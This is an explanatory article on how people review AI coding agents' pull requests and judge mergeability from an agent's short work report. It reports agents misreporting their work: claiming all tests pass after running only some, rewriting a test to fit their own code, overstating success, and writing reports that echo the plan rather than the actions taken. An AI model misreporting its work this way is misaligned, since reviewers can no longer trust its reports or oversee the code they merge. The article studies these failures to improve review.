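# Human review of AI-written code: judging whether to merge from a short account of the agent's work

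## From watching an agent to reviewing its pull request

In human review of AI-written code, a person examines a code change that an AI system produced and decides whether to add it to a working program. The AI system is a coding agent, which reads a project's code, edits files and runs commands on its own to complete a task. Some agents work inside a programmer's editor while the programmer watches. Others work unattended on a remote machine, sometimes for hours, and return a proposed change with a written account of what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report instead of following each step. The reviewer then has to judge a long piece of work from a short description, a list of altered lines and any test results included with the change.

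### The parts of a code change

A repository is a project's folder together with the history of every file in it. Programmers save their work there in commits. Each commit records one exact state of the code, called a revision. Git, the program that tracks revisions, gives each one a 40-character identifier, according to GitHub. The identifier matters for review because it shows which revision a test ran on. Another edit makes a new revision, and the old test result may not hold for it.

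A programmer opens a branch, a parallel version of the repository, to work without disturbing colleagues. A diff shows the line-by-line differences between two revisions. For a sixty-line change in a project of a million lines, the diff shows those sixty lines with a little surrounding text. This makes the change quick to read, but leaves out code elsewhere that depends on the changed lines.

A pull request (PR) proposes merging one branch's changes into another, usually the main one. GitHub is a widely used website for hosting repositories. According to its *About pull requests*, the page for each request shows the author's description, the reviewers' comments, the commits, the results of automated checks, the diff, and whether anything still blocks the merge.

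Most of those automated checks come from continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program and runs its tests each time someone submits a commit. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the one the test's writer expected. A pass means that the tests that ran gave the expected results, but behaviour that no test covers could still be wrong.

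In code review, another person reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for a different one. Merging adds the branch's changes to the main version of the code, from which a company typically builds the software its customers use. Teams can set GitHub to block merges into the main version until the required tests pass and a reviewer has approved the change.

### An unattended session, step by step

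A session is one run of an agent on a task, from the instruction to the final message. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* distinguishes agents in the editor, which need the programmer's active participation, from the cloud agent, which takes an assignment and returns a pull request. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub sell cloud agents (Codex, Claude Code and Copilot), and their documentation describes much the same sequence of steps.

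The operator, the person who sets the task, starts by typing a request or assigning the agent an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed in the repository. When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub sends the agent the title, the description and any existing comments. Comments added to the issue later do not reach the agent, even if they correct the requirement.

The service then copies the repository onto a fresh machine and runs a setup script that installs what the project needs. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that in Codex, the agent has no internet access by default after setup, and the service removes stored secrets before the agent starts. These precautions may prevent tests that need a password or a live outside service from running. Anthropic warns that a session may start even if its setup script fails, without whatever the script failed to install.

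The agent then explores and edits the code. OpenAI describes a loop in which the agent runs commands in a terminal, changes code, runs checks and tries to validate the result. The agent usually has to backtrack. For example, if an edit breaks something, the agent reads the error, undoes the edit and tries another way. Copilot can also hand part of the exploration to a subagent, a second agent with a narrower assignment.

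The agent also runs tests as part of the same loop, and it often chooses which ones. If the repository contains an `AGENTS.md` file, Codex uses it to find the project's test commands. Running every test in a large project can take a long time, while the tests next to the edited file may finish in seconds, so a later "tests pass" may refer to all the tests or only to those few.

When the agent finishes, it hands over its work. Codex displays its answer and a diff, and the operator can open a pull request from there. Claude Code pushes its branch to GitHub and, when the operator clicks a button, creates the pull request with a generated title and description. Copilot, given an issue, opens the pull request itself and requests a review when it has finished. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and established, including any PR description it writes.

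An agent can keep changing the code after it has reported on its work. Agents from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, automatically try to fix CI failures on the pull requests they create, up to ten times per pull request according to Cursor's *Capabilities*. A reviewer who opens the pull request after these fixes may therefore find a description of an earlier version of the code.

### The customer import

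In a hypothetical case, a company loads new customers into its database from files, and some customers now appear twice. A developer tells a coding agent to make the import skip duplicates.

The agent finds the import code and first tries to add a uniqueness rule to the database, which would block a second customer with the same e-mail address. The command fails because the customer table already contains duplicates. The agent instead changes the application code so that the import looks up each e-mail address before adding a customer and skips the entry if it finds a match. An existing test checked that the import kept duplicates, so the agent changes it to check that the import skips them. The agent runs the import tests, which pass, but not the rest of the project's tests, and opens a pull request with this report: "Duplicate customers are now skipped. All tests pass."

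The first of those sentences is true as long as only one import runs at a time. If two employees start imports in the same minute and both files contain the same new customer, the first import checks for the address and finds nothing. The second checks before the first has saved its entry and also finds nothing, so both add the customer. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the timing of the two processes. The uniqueness rule would have prevented the duplicate, because the database applies it when saving an entry. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* lists wrong behaviour under a race condition among the faults that can get through every test.

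The second sentence goes beyond the evidence, because the agent ran only the import tests and nobody knows what the others would have shown. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, and both sentences would sound ordinary in a colleague's message.

### Why watching does not scale

The developer could have watched the agent work. Anthropic's cloud sessions let users either follow and steer the work throughout or step away and come back when it is done. Someone watching attentively would have seen the uniqueness rule fail and might have asked the agent to clean up the old duplicates first.

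But the vendors have built these products for people who aren't watching. A Claude Code session in the cloud keeps running after the user closes the browser tab, and it has no manual permission mode. In "auto" mode, an automatic filter called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the operator. In "accept edits" mode, the agent makes its changes and pushes its branch without stopping for approval. A planning mode involves a person only at the start, when the agent proposes an approach and waits for approval before it edits anything.

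Each task also gets its own session and its own branch, so an operator can start a second task while the first is running. Suppose a developer starts eight in a day and each runs for three hours:

8 sessions × 3 hours = 24 hours of agent activity

Watching one day's sessions in full would take a developer three eight-hour working days, with no time for anything else. By then the agents could have produced another 48 hours of activity. Even at triple speed, watching one day's sessions would take a full working day.

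Three hours is an assumption, and products differ. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a hard limit of 59 minutes per session, so watching eight Copilot sessions would take at most 7 hours and 52 minutes, which just fits into an eight-hour day. But GitHub's review guide describes one developer starting a dozen sessions before lunch, and watching those could take up to 11 hours and 48 minutes.

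These sums count every minute equally, so they can overstate how long a person would need to watch. Much of a session can be waiting for installations and tests, which the person could skip. But it is hard to know which parts to watch. In the customer import, the informative moment is one failed command, which might take a few seconds of a three-hour session, and nothing marks it beforehand.

Reviewers of human code mostly did not watch their colleagues type either. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this worked because senior engineers happened to read code faster than juniors could write it. Review kept up without anyone planning for it, and the team learned its own system in the process. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so the old arrangement does not carry over unchanged, even for someone who never wanted to watch.

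### What reaches the reviewer

The reviewer, who decides whether to merge the change, normally receives the diff, the work report and the results of any checks that have run. Cursor's agents can add screenshots, videos and references to logs. The reviewer may also get a link to the session record, which is the stored log of messages, commands, command output and file edits. The events of the customer import session leave the following traces.

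| Event in the session | In the diff | In the work report | In the session record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uniqueness rule fails on existing data | Nothing | Nothing | The command and its error |
| The agent compares e-mail addresses in application code | The new lines | "Duplicate customers are now skipped" | The edit |
| The agent changes a test that expected the import to keep duplicates | The altered test | Nothing | The edit and what led to it |
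| The agent runs only the import tests | Nothing | "All tests pass" | The command, which names those tests |
| The agent never tries two imports at once | Nothing | Nothing | No entry |

The abandoned approach is probably the most serious loss here. Its error message was the only sign in the session that the customer table already held duplicates. The merged change would leave those duplicates in place, and a reviewer with only the diff and the report has no reason to ask about them. The missing concurrency check is harder to recover, because a check that never ran does not appear in any log. A reader has to think of the check to notice that it is missing.

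Check results can also be weaker evidence than they appear. When Copilot pushes changes to a pull request, GitHub by default does not run the project's automated workflows until a person has inspected the changes and clicked a button to allow them, because the workflows may have access to secrets. Until then, the only test evidence on the page may be the agent's own statement in the description that "All tests pass". Anthropic tells users on a help page that when they review a pull request with its tests, they can have confidence in the solution "because the tests pass". That confidence would be misplaced for the customer import, because the agent rewrote one of the passing tests to match its own code and none of the tests runs two imports together. Wrong or unsupported reports are not rare either. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they examined.

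Some of this is still available to reviewers. Every commit message from Copilot's cloud agent links to the session logs, which GitHub presents as a way to see the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. A reviewer of the customer import who followed such a link could find the failed uniqueness rule. GitHub contrasts this with sessions in an editor, where decisions are "lost to time unless committed". For products that link to their logs, the record helps only if someone opens it and finds the right passage.

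The interfaces do not always help with that. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) describes a March 2026 change after which the logs include the output of the setup steps but hide a subagent's activity until the reader expands it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code automatically condenses long sessions into summaries as they run. The original messages remain readable in the cloud session, but an operator who continues the work in a local terminal gets the summary instead. Deleting a session permanently removes its data. The diff view can also be incomplete, since it can omit changes made by commands the agent ran, such as a code formatter, before the first push, and afterwards omits anything the agent has not yet pushed.

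### The operator and the independent reviewer

The operator and the reviewer are often the same person in a small project, but in a team they may be two people who know different things when they read the pull request.

The operator of the customer import knows why the change was requested. Sales staff may have complained about double mailings, in which case matching on e-mail addresses is what they wanted. But if the company has business customers who share one office e-mail address, the new code will silently skip real customers. The operator may also know why an earlier programmer wrote a test that expected the import to keep duplicates. An independent reviewer sees that the test changed but cannot tell from the diff whether the old expectation was obsolete or somebody still relies on it. According to GitHub's review guide, the agent doesn't know about a team's past incidents or about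 operational limits that nobody wrote into the repository, so the reviewer has to supply that context. An independent reviewer may have that context for the system as a whole and still not know why this change was requested.

The reviewer may not even see the same written task that the agent received. Copilot gets the issue as it stood at the time of assignment, while the reviewer also sees any later edits and comments. If the requirement changed in between, a mismatch between the issue and the code may look like the agent's mistake. In scheduled runs, which GitHub calls automations, the operator may have written the instruction long before, and no person starts the individual session.

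Knowing the intent helps the operator review the change, but the operator also asked for it and may be waiting for it, which can give them a stake in the result. In a repository that requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it too. For the customer import, that second person would start with a two-sentence report and a diff, and would have to ask the operator what "duplicate" was supposed to mean.

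## What makes a change fit to merge

A change is mergeable if, by the project's own standards, the project should accept it into the main code as it stands. A change that needs another half hour of work is not mergeable yet. Standards differ between projects, so the same sixty lines may be good enough for a small internal tool but not for a library that thousands of other programs depend on. A change can pass its checks, and even be merged, when the project should not have accepted it.

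Most companies should not merge the customer import change as it is, even though it passed every test the agent ran, because two simultaneous imports can still create duplicates and the old duplicates remain in the table. But a company where one clerk runs one import a week might reasonably merge it now and clean up the table later.

### Tests, correctness, reviewability and the merge itself

A correct change does what it is supposed to do in every situation where it will be used. A change can pass its tests without being correct, as the customer import does. A correct change can also fail a test. The old import test required duplicates to stay, so even a correct fix would have failed it until someone changed the test.

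Correct code can still be unfit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a C++ project whose maintainer wanted a helper function, `LOG_WARNING`, to send every warning to the error stream. For warnings several lines long, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. Users see the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the helper to write to a log file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the rest will stay on the screen. The task's criteria treat this as a reason to refuse the patch.

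A pull request is reviewable if it gives a reviewer enough context and evidence, and is limited enough in scope, for them to decide with reasonable effort. This is separate from whether the change is fit to merge. A one-line security fix inside a diff of 3,000 reformatted lines, with no description, may be fit to merge, but a reviewer could spend an afternoon finding that out. A reviewer should refuse a short, candid, well-tested pull request for a feature the project has decided not to offer, even though it is easy to review.

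The fact that a change was merged does not show that it was fit to merge. A project that lets a bot merge everything with passing checks will contain merged changes that nobody has read. Even when people read a change, they may not verify what it claims to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to the scheduling program Cal.com in which Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, claimed to have cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new performance test, a colleague approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after Devin proposed it. The speed-up may well be real, but nobody reported running the measurement again, and the merge is no evidence that anyone confirmed the result.

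### What maintainers ask for

FrontierCode, the source of the warning example, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its makers at Cognition tried to write mergeability down in a form that software can grade. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and set criteria of six kinds:

- **Behavioural correctness:** the patch solves the problem.
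- **Regression safety:** it breaks nothing that worked before.
- **Mechanical cleanliness:** it passes the project's build, formatting and style checks.
- **Test correctness:** the agent's own tests capture the behaviour the maintainer wanted.
- **Scope:** the patch touches only what it needs to.
- **Code quality:** it follows the project's conventions, and colleagues can read it.

The maintainers also marked each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and a patch that passes them all gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Reviewers decide much like this, since they would reject a change that deletes customer data even if the code were neatly formatted.

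An agent's own tests are little help in judging whether a patch stays within the scope of its task. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 2,717 edits that the task did not need across 6,724 agent patches. It then simulated a clean-up that removed one piece of a patch at a time and left it out if the agent's tests still passed. The clean-up caught 69.9% of the unneeded edits, but only 57.5% of the pieces it removed were unneeded, so the tests often still passed without a piece that the task needed. Another 22.7% of the unneeded edits stayed in because an agent's test depended on them. A reviewer who wants to know why a patch touches a particular file has to ask, because passing tests show almost nothing about the reason.

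### When people judge patches that tests have already scored

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared test results with human judgement twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. The agent's code passed the tests from the human solutions 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then examined one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

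Four of those 15 patches had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. One also did not implement the core function correctly.

One of the 15 tasks was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji stored as several characters. The agent's version worked, but it counted the characters with new code although the project already had a function for that, and it repeated unnecessary checks. METR estimated that the patch needed 15 minutes of human work. The four test-passing patches needed 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks. A good deal of the work judged "not mergeable" was therefore nearly finished. METR calls these time estimates very rough, and the people who made them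 did not maintain the projects and knew the source of the code.

For its larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of widely used Python projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 issues, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches by running tests. The AI-written patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a given patch, though it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed.

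The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of 68% instead of 100%:

34% of a model's patches accepted ÷ 68% = 50% adjusted

On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

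Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, turning down about one in three changes that their own projects had once merged. Yet they rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. Some of the rejections may come from standards that have changed since the original merge. Many are probably ordinary disagreements over finishing touches, so one reviewer's refusal is fairly weak evidence against a patch.

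Maintainers who refused an AI patch gave poor code quality, damage to other code or failure of the core function as the main reason. Refusals for code quality are the least surprising, because the tests did not measure it. The functional failures are more worrying for anyone who relies on tests, and they did not fall steadily as scores rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With the next two Anthropic models, the problems shifted towards code quality, and then code quality improved too. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality.

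The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their figures can't separate the project's strictness from the maintainer's.

The study differed from ordinary review in several ways. The maintainers had no working CI, although METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because all four test-passing patches in the earlier study had lacked adequate tests. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot produce mergeable work, and it suspects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The comparison is still evidence against treating passing tests as a sufficient reason to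 merge.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in METR's comparison, and METR notes that later models might perform differently. FrontierCode provides some newer results. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model they tried, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These are weighted scores, not shares of mergeable patches, so they can't be compared directly with METR's results. Cognition sells a coding agent, and it keeps the benchmark's tasks private to prevent models from training on them, which makes the criteria hard for outsiders to check. The benchmark has also changed since June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution, and Cognition's public leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

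### What a merge rate counts

An agent's merge rate is the share of its pull requests that end up in the main code. Researchers and vendors can calculate it from public GitHub data without reading any code, but it can be mistaken for a quality score.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tested that reading in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* They collected 11,048 closed agent pull requests from popular open-source projects and excluded 1,249 that had no human comments. They drew 717 of the remaining 9,799 and inspected the comments, check results and commits by hand. Two people classified each case independently.

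| Outcome | What the pull request showed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (353) | A clear failure by the agent | 126 | 35.7% |
| | A workflow reason | 110 | 31.2% |
| | No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |
| Merged (364) | No visible feedback loop | 288 | 79.1% |
| | Reviewer feedback, then revisions by the agent | 28 | 7.7% |
| | Commits by the reviewer | 28 | 7.7% |
| | Too little evidence to classify | 20 | 5.5% |

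The workflow reasons included duplicates, inactivity and changes superseded by other work. A mergeable change can be closed for these reasons. If two agents fix the same bug, for example, the project needs only one fix and closes the other, which lowers the merge rate. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found a similar mix among 8,106 bug-fix pull requests, including failing tests, incomplete fixes, and workflow and timing reasons.

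Merges are ambiguous as well. In 56 of the 364 merged cases (15.4%), a reviewer either asked for revisions or changed the code themselves. On one Copilot pull request to GitHub's Primer components, a reviewer added corrective commits and then merged. That merge counts as a success for Copilot, although the reviewer evidently did not think the change was fit to merge as submitted. For the 79.1% with no visible feedback loop, the public record looks the same whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing to correct or only glanced at the title.

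These ambiguities are large enough to upset a comparison between agents. Among the 9,799 pull requests, projects merged 71.0% of those from OpenAI Codex and 53.6% of those from Devin. Yet clear agent failures made up 47.8% of Codex's inspected rejections and only 24.2% of Devin's. Applying those shares to all of each agent's rejections gives a rough estimate:

Codex: 1,155 rejections × 47.8% ≈ 552 clear failures, or 13.8% of its 3,989 pull requests

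Devin: 1,567 rejections × 24.2% ≈ 379 clear failures, or 11.2% of its 3,380 pull requests

So the agent whose merge rate was 17 points lower may have failed slightly less often. But if every unexplained rejection were an agent failure, both agents would have failed about a quarter of the time. The estimate is too crude to rank them, so either could be better despite the difference in merge rate.

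Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster, and ran some of the merged code. Projects had merged 57% of the pull requests that were already closed. The acceptance rate rose with the agent's track record in the project, from between 31% and 37% to 70%. The contents of the fix, including its tests and measurements, made no detectable difference, except that merged fixes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they changed.

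The team reran 30 speed fixes that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. All 30 came from pull requests that had changed a test, so they are not a random sample of merged fixes. They also concern speed, which is unusually hard to judge by reading code.

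### What goes with a merge during review

If quality only partly explains which changes get merged, events during the review might explain more. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. Nachuma and Zibran used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with each factor while holding the others constant.

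Receiving at least one review had the strongest link with merging. Large changes were less likely to be merged, as were pull requests with a force push, which replaces a branch's history and can leave a reviewer's comments attached to commits that are no longer in the branch. Neither the number of commits nor changes to test files showed a significant link with merging once the model accounted for the other factors.

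Nachuma and Zibran present these as associations, and the link with review doesn't mean that assigning a reviewer to a poor change will make it mergeable. They suggest that reviewers put their effort into changes that already look viable. If so, a change's promise would explain both why it was reviewed and why it was merged.

Nachuma and Zibran also classified 60 cases by hand, half of them merged. In all 30 merged cases, the reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent revised the code accordingly. This seems to contradict Peralta and colleagues, who found reviewer involvement in only 15.4% of merges. The difference is probably due to selection, because Nachuma and Zibran chose their cases partly on purpose and built their categories from review discussions. Their cases illustrate how a reviewed change gets accepted, but the larger hand-checked sample from Peralta and colleagues is a better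 guide to how often reviewers are involved in merges.

The choice of projects also affects the reported merge rates. Both teams drew on AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests, but Nachuma and Zibran included projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), while Peralta and colleagues required at least 500. Among closed pull requests, about 77% were merged in the broader set and 61% in the narrower one.

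### The questions behind the decision

A reviewer who cannot rely on test results or merge history has to judge the change itself, and that comes down to five questions.

A change that is fit to merge does what the operator asked. A test can check this for a particular input, but only after people agree on the right result. In one of METR's stdlib-js tasks, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions did not specify which to do, and the tests did not cover it. The customer import has the same problem on a larger scale, since no test can establish whether two customers with the same e-mail address are duplicates or colleagues in a shared office.

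**Does it break anything?** Tests are most useful for this question, particularly those written before the agent started. A failing test can prove that the change breaks something the project relies on, unless the test is out of date. The change may still have broken something even if every test passes.

**Does it fit the codebase?** Automatic checks can verify formatting and some rules about types or file locations. It usually takes someone who knows the code to notice that a change duplicates an existing function, as the emoji function did when it reimplemented character counting.

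**Can someone maintain it?** This depends on future changes and the people who will make them, so no test can settle it. A reviewer can at least try to explain the change without the agent's help and imagine a likely next request. For the customer import, that might be a web form for adding customers. The agent put its check in the import code, so whoever builds the form would have to know about the check and repeat it.

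**Should the change exist at all?** A change can pass its tests even if nobody wants the behaviour they check. Of the 30 unmerged cases that Nachuma and Zibran examined, ten failed over disagreements about design, the most common reason, and two failed because of CI. The customer import could also fail over its design. If the company is willing to clean up its old duplicates, the uniqueness rule that the agent abandoned would protect both the import and the web form, and the reviewer should ask for that rule instead of a better version of the agent's check.

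## What the agent's report can establish and how often it is true

Reviewers usually read the agent's report before the code, but the report's wording rarely shows how much evidence supports each sentence.

### What would check each claim

Reviewers can sort the claims in a report by the evidence needed to check them. The diff is enough to check a claim about the final code, such as "the import now looks up each e-mail address". For a claim about behaviour, someone has to run the program, because code that looks right can still do the wrong thing. The reviewer needs the session record to check a claim about what the agent did, such as which tests it ran, because neither the diff nor running the program would show this.

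Reasons are harder to check. The record of the customer import shows that the uniqueness rule failed just before the agent changed approach, which makes the reason for the change fairly clear, but only the operator knows why the company wanted duplicates removed.

Claims of absence, such as "nothing else changed", can cover more than they appear to. The complete diff settles that claim for the files in the repository, but it doesn't show what the agent did elsewhere, such as deleting rows from a test database. To check that, the reviewer would have to look through the commands in the session record. "Nothing else is affected" is a much larger claim because unchanged code may depend on the changed lines, and no single piece of evidence settles it.

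The two sentences of the customer-import report contain at least six claims between them.

| Claim | Kind | What would check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Duplicate customers are now skipped"** | | | |
| The import has code that skips matching entries | Final code | The diff | True |
| The code works when an import runs | Behaviour | Importing a known duplicate | True for one import at a time |
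| No duplicate gets through in any other situation | Absence | Running two imports at once, among other things | False |
| "Duplicate" means "same e-mail address" | Reason | Asking the operator | Unknown |
| **"All tests pass"** | | | |
| The agent ran all the tests | What was done | The session record | False |
| All the tests pass on this revision | Behaviour | Running them | Unknown |

The last two rows can differ. If the reviewer runs all the tests and they pass, "All tests pass" is true of the code, but the agent had no basis for writing it because it had run only the import tests. It would have written the same sentence if the change had broken the invoicing tests. A report is faithful if the session record supports every claim, in the scope and with the certainty stated. By that standard, "All tests pass" is unfaithful even if true, whereas "The import tests pass; I did not run the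 others" would have been faithful.

### True reports that leave out what matters

Suppose the agent had written: "The import now skips an entry if a customer with the same e-mail address exists. The import tests pass." The session record supports both sentences, but the reviewer would not learn from them that the table already contains duplicates, or that the agent rewrote a test that expected the old behaviour. Checking each sentence against the record would not reveal these omissions, because both sentences are true.

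Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much agents' reports omit. They had agents work on 37 issues from SWE-bench Verified, saved each session at four points, and wrote questions from the facts about failures, decisions, progress and risks in those records. A language model that read everything in the session recovered 92.7% of the answers, while the same model reading only the agent's reports recovered 52.0%. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap at the end of the session was still 34.8 percentage points, although the researchers had asked the agent to assess the remaining risks in the last step of each session.

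In one of these sessions, on the web framework Django, the agent noticed that its change could cause a server error in some projects. In those projects, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device would get the error instead of an ordinary logout. The agent's progress reports did not convey this, so a reviewer relying on them would have had no reason to test for it.

Two people examined a sample of the missing facts, and both found that the largest group was facts the agent had mentioned without enough detail (55.4% and 59.2% of the gap, by their separate estimates). Xu and colleagues then added a bare mention of the missing fact to some reports, which made no measurable difference. Adding the evidence itself raised recovery by about 19 points over the bare mention. In the customer import, a bare mention would be "I ran into a database error along the way", while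 the evidence would be "The uniqueness rule failed because the table already holds duplicates", which the reviewer could act on.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem for a reviewer. The questions come from the session record, which gives a reader with the full record an advantage, and a reviewer doesn't need every fact in it to decide whether to merge. But when two language models separately picked the questions that would matter to a supervisor, the gap on the questions both chose was still 36 points, though people might have picked different ones.

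Omissions are even larger in real sessions, though the measure is cruder. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared final messages with the logged actions in 5,851 sessions and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, since a report that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. The share was about the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so a sparse report is not much of a warning sign. More troubling for reviewers, the further an agent strayed from the plan it had announced, the more its final report tended to resemble that plan instead of what it did.

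An agent's report can be true and reasonably full even when its code is wrong. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks and a file of general rules for the repository. One rule asked for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks did not ask for these keys, but OpenAI's Codex CLI added the requirement anyway. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete with all tests passing, while fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed. The agent's own tests did pass, so a reviewer who checked only the statement about tests would have found it correct each time. All 11 steps came from four repositories, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

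### How much a report of success should reassure a reviewer

A report of success is weak evidence if agents also write one for most of their bad changes. Some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose 300 of 1,000 changes are unfit to merge, a risk of 30%. The agent reports success for 95% of the fit changes and 70% of the unfit ones:

Fit changes with a report of success: 700 × 95% = 665

Unfit changes with a report of success: 300 × 70% = 210

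Risk after reading the report: 210 ÷ (665 + 210) = 24%

The reviewer started with a risk of 30% and still faces 24%. Now suppose that the reviewer ignores the report and runs a check that passes 95% of fit changes and only 20% of unfit ones:

Unfit changes that pass the check: 300 × 20% = 60

Risk after a pass: 60 ÷ (665 + 60) ≈ 8%

The report and the check both support merging the same 665 fit changes. The check is more useful only because fewer unfit changes pass it. A more detailed or confident report would help only if agents wrote it less often for unfit changes.

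Bad news from the agent is much more informative than a report of success. In the same example, the agent does not report success for 125 changes, and 90 of those (72%) are unfit. A reviewer has good reason to believe an agent that admits a problem, even if its reports of success are weak evidence.

Reviewers can also easily count the same evidence twice, for example by treating "All tests pass" in the description and a green mark from a server running the same tests as separate evidence. If the report of success and the passing check were independent, a change with both would have a risk of about 6%. But if the agent reports success because it saw that same check pass, the report adds no evidence and the risk stays at 8%.

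Real agents' tests may be much worse than the invented check at distinguishing good changes from bad ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined a sample of agents' first attempts at programming tasks. In 61.3% of them, the agent's last test run passed and the agent claimed success in its closing message. Yet a passing last run was not clearly associated with fewer "silent misses", the failures that the study compared with accepted submissions. The sample was stratified by outcome, so the 61.3% figure does not show how often this happens in everyday use.

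### Unfaithful reports in real sessions

Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on false reports. They sampled reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions logged with the developers' consent, and found an unfaithful claim in more than a third of the reports.

Before measuring how often agents make wrong or unsupported claims about their work, Yang and colleagues wanted examples they could be sure of. They started with 1,221 annotations from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued moments when developers objected to what an agent did or claimed. They kept only claims about the work that the user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported, which left 395. For 56 of these, there was not enough information in the records to determine what had gone wrong. The team sorted the other 339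 into eleven subtypes.

| Category | What the agent got wrong | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45) | A number or what it meant | 11 |
| | Whether or when it did something, or what that changed | 13 |
| | The result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | Where information came from | 3 |
| | Which feature or component the work applied to | 13 |
| | Which version of the code or product contained the work | 12 |
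| Overstated success (235) | Completeness: a required part was missing | 110 |
| | Conditions: the promised behaviour failed in some situation | 71 |
| | Proof: a partial result stood in for a working feature | 56 |
| Faulty explanations (42) | A cause that nobody had established | 25 |
| | A wrong rule about how a tool or the code behaves | 17 |

Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the rows add up to more than 339. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. In one such case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client instead of the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. In another case, the agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search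 page still set its own limit of 100, so the new default had no effect there. "Duplicate customers are now skipped" would belong with this case, because the import skips duplicates only under some conditions.

Agents seldom made up the work they reported. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the pull request tracked. Another reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the project had merged the pull request over an hour before the agent wrote the fix. A reviewer looking for signs of real effort would have found plenty in both sessions.

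The proportions cover only mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted. One user noticed that a count had jumped from 6 to 14 after four additions, which is easy to spot. Users may never notice a wrong explanation of a bug's cause if the bug goes away, so wrong explanations could be more common than the table suggests.

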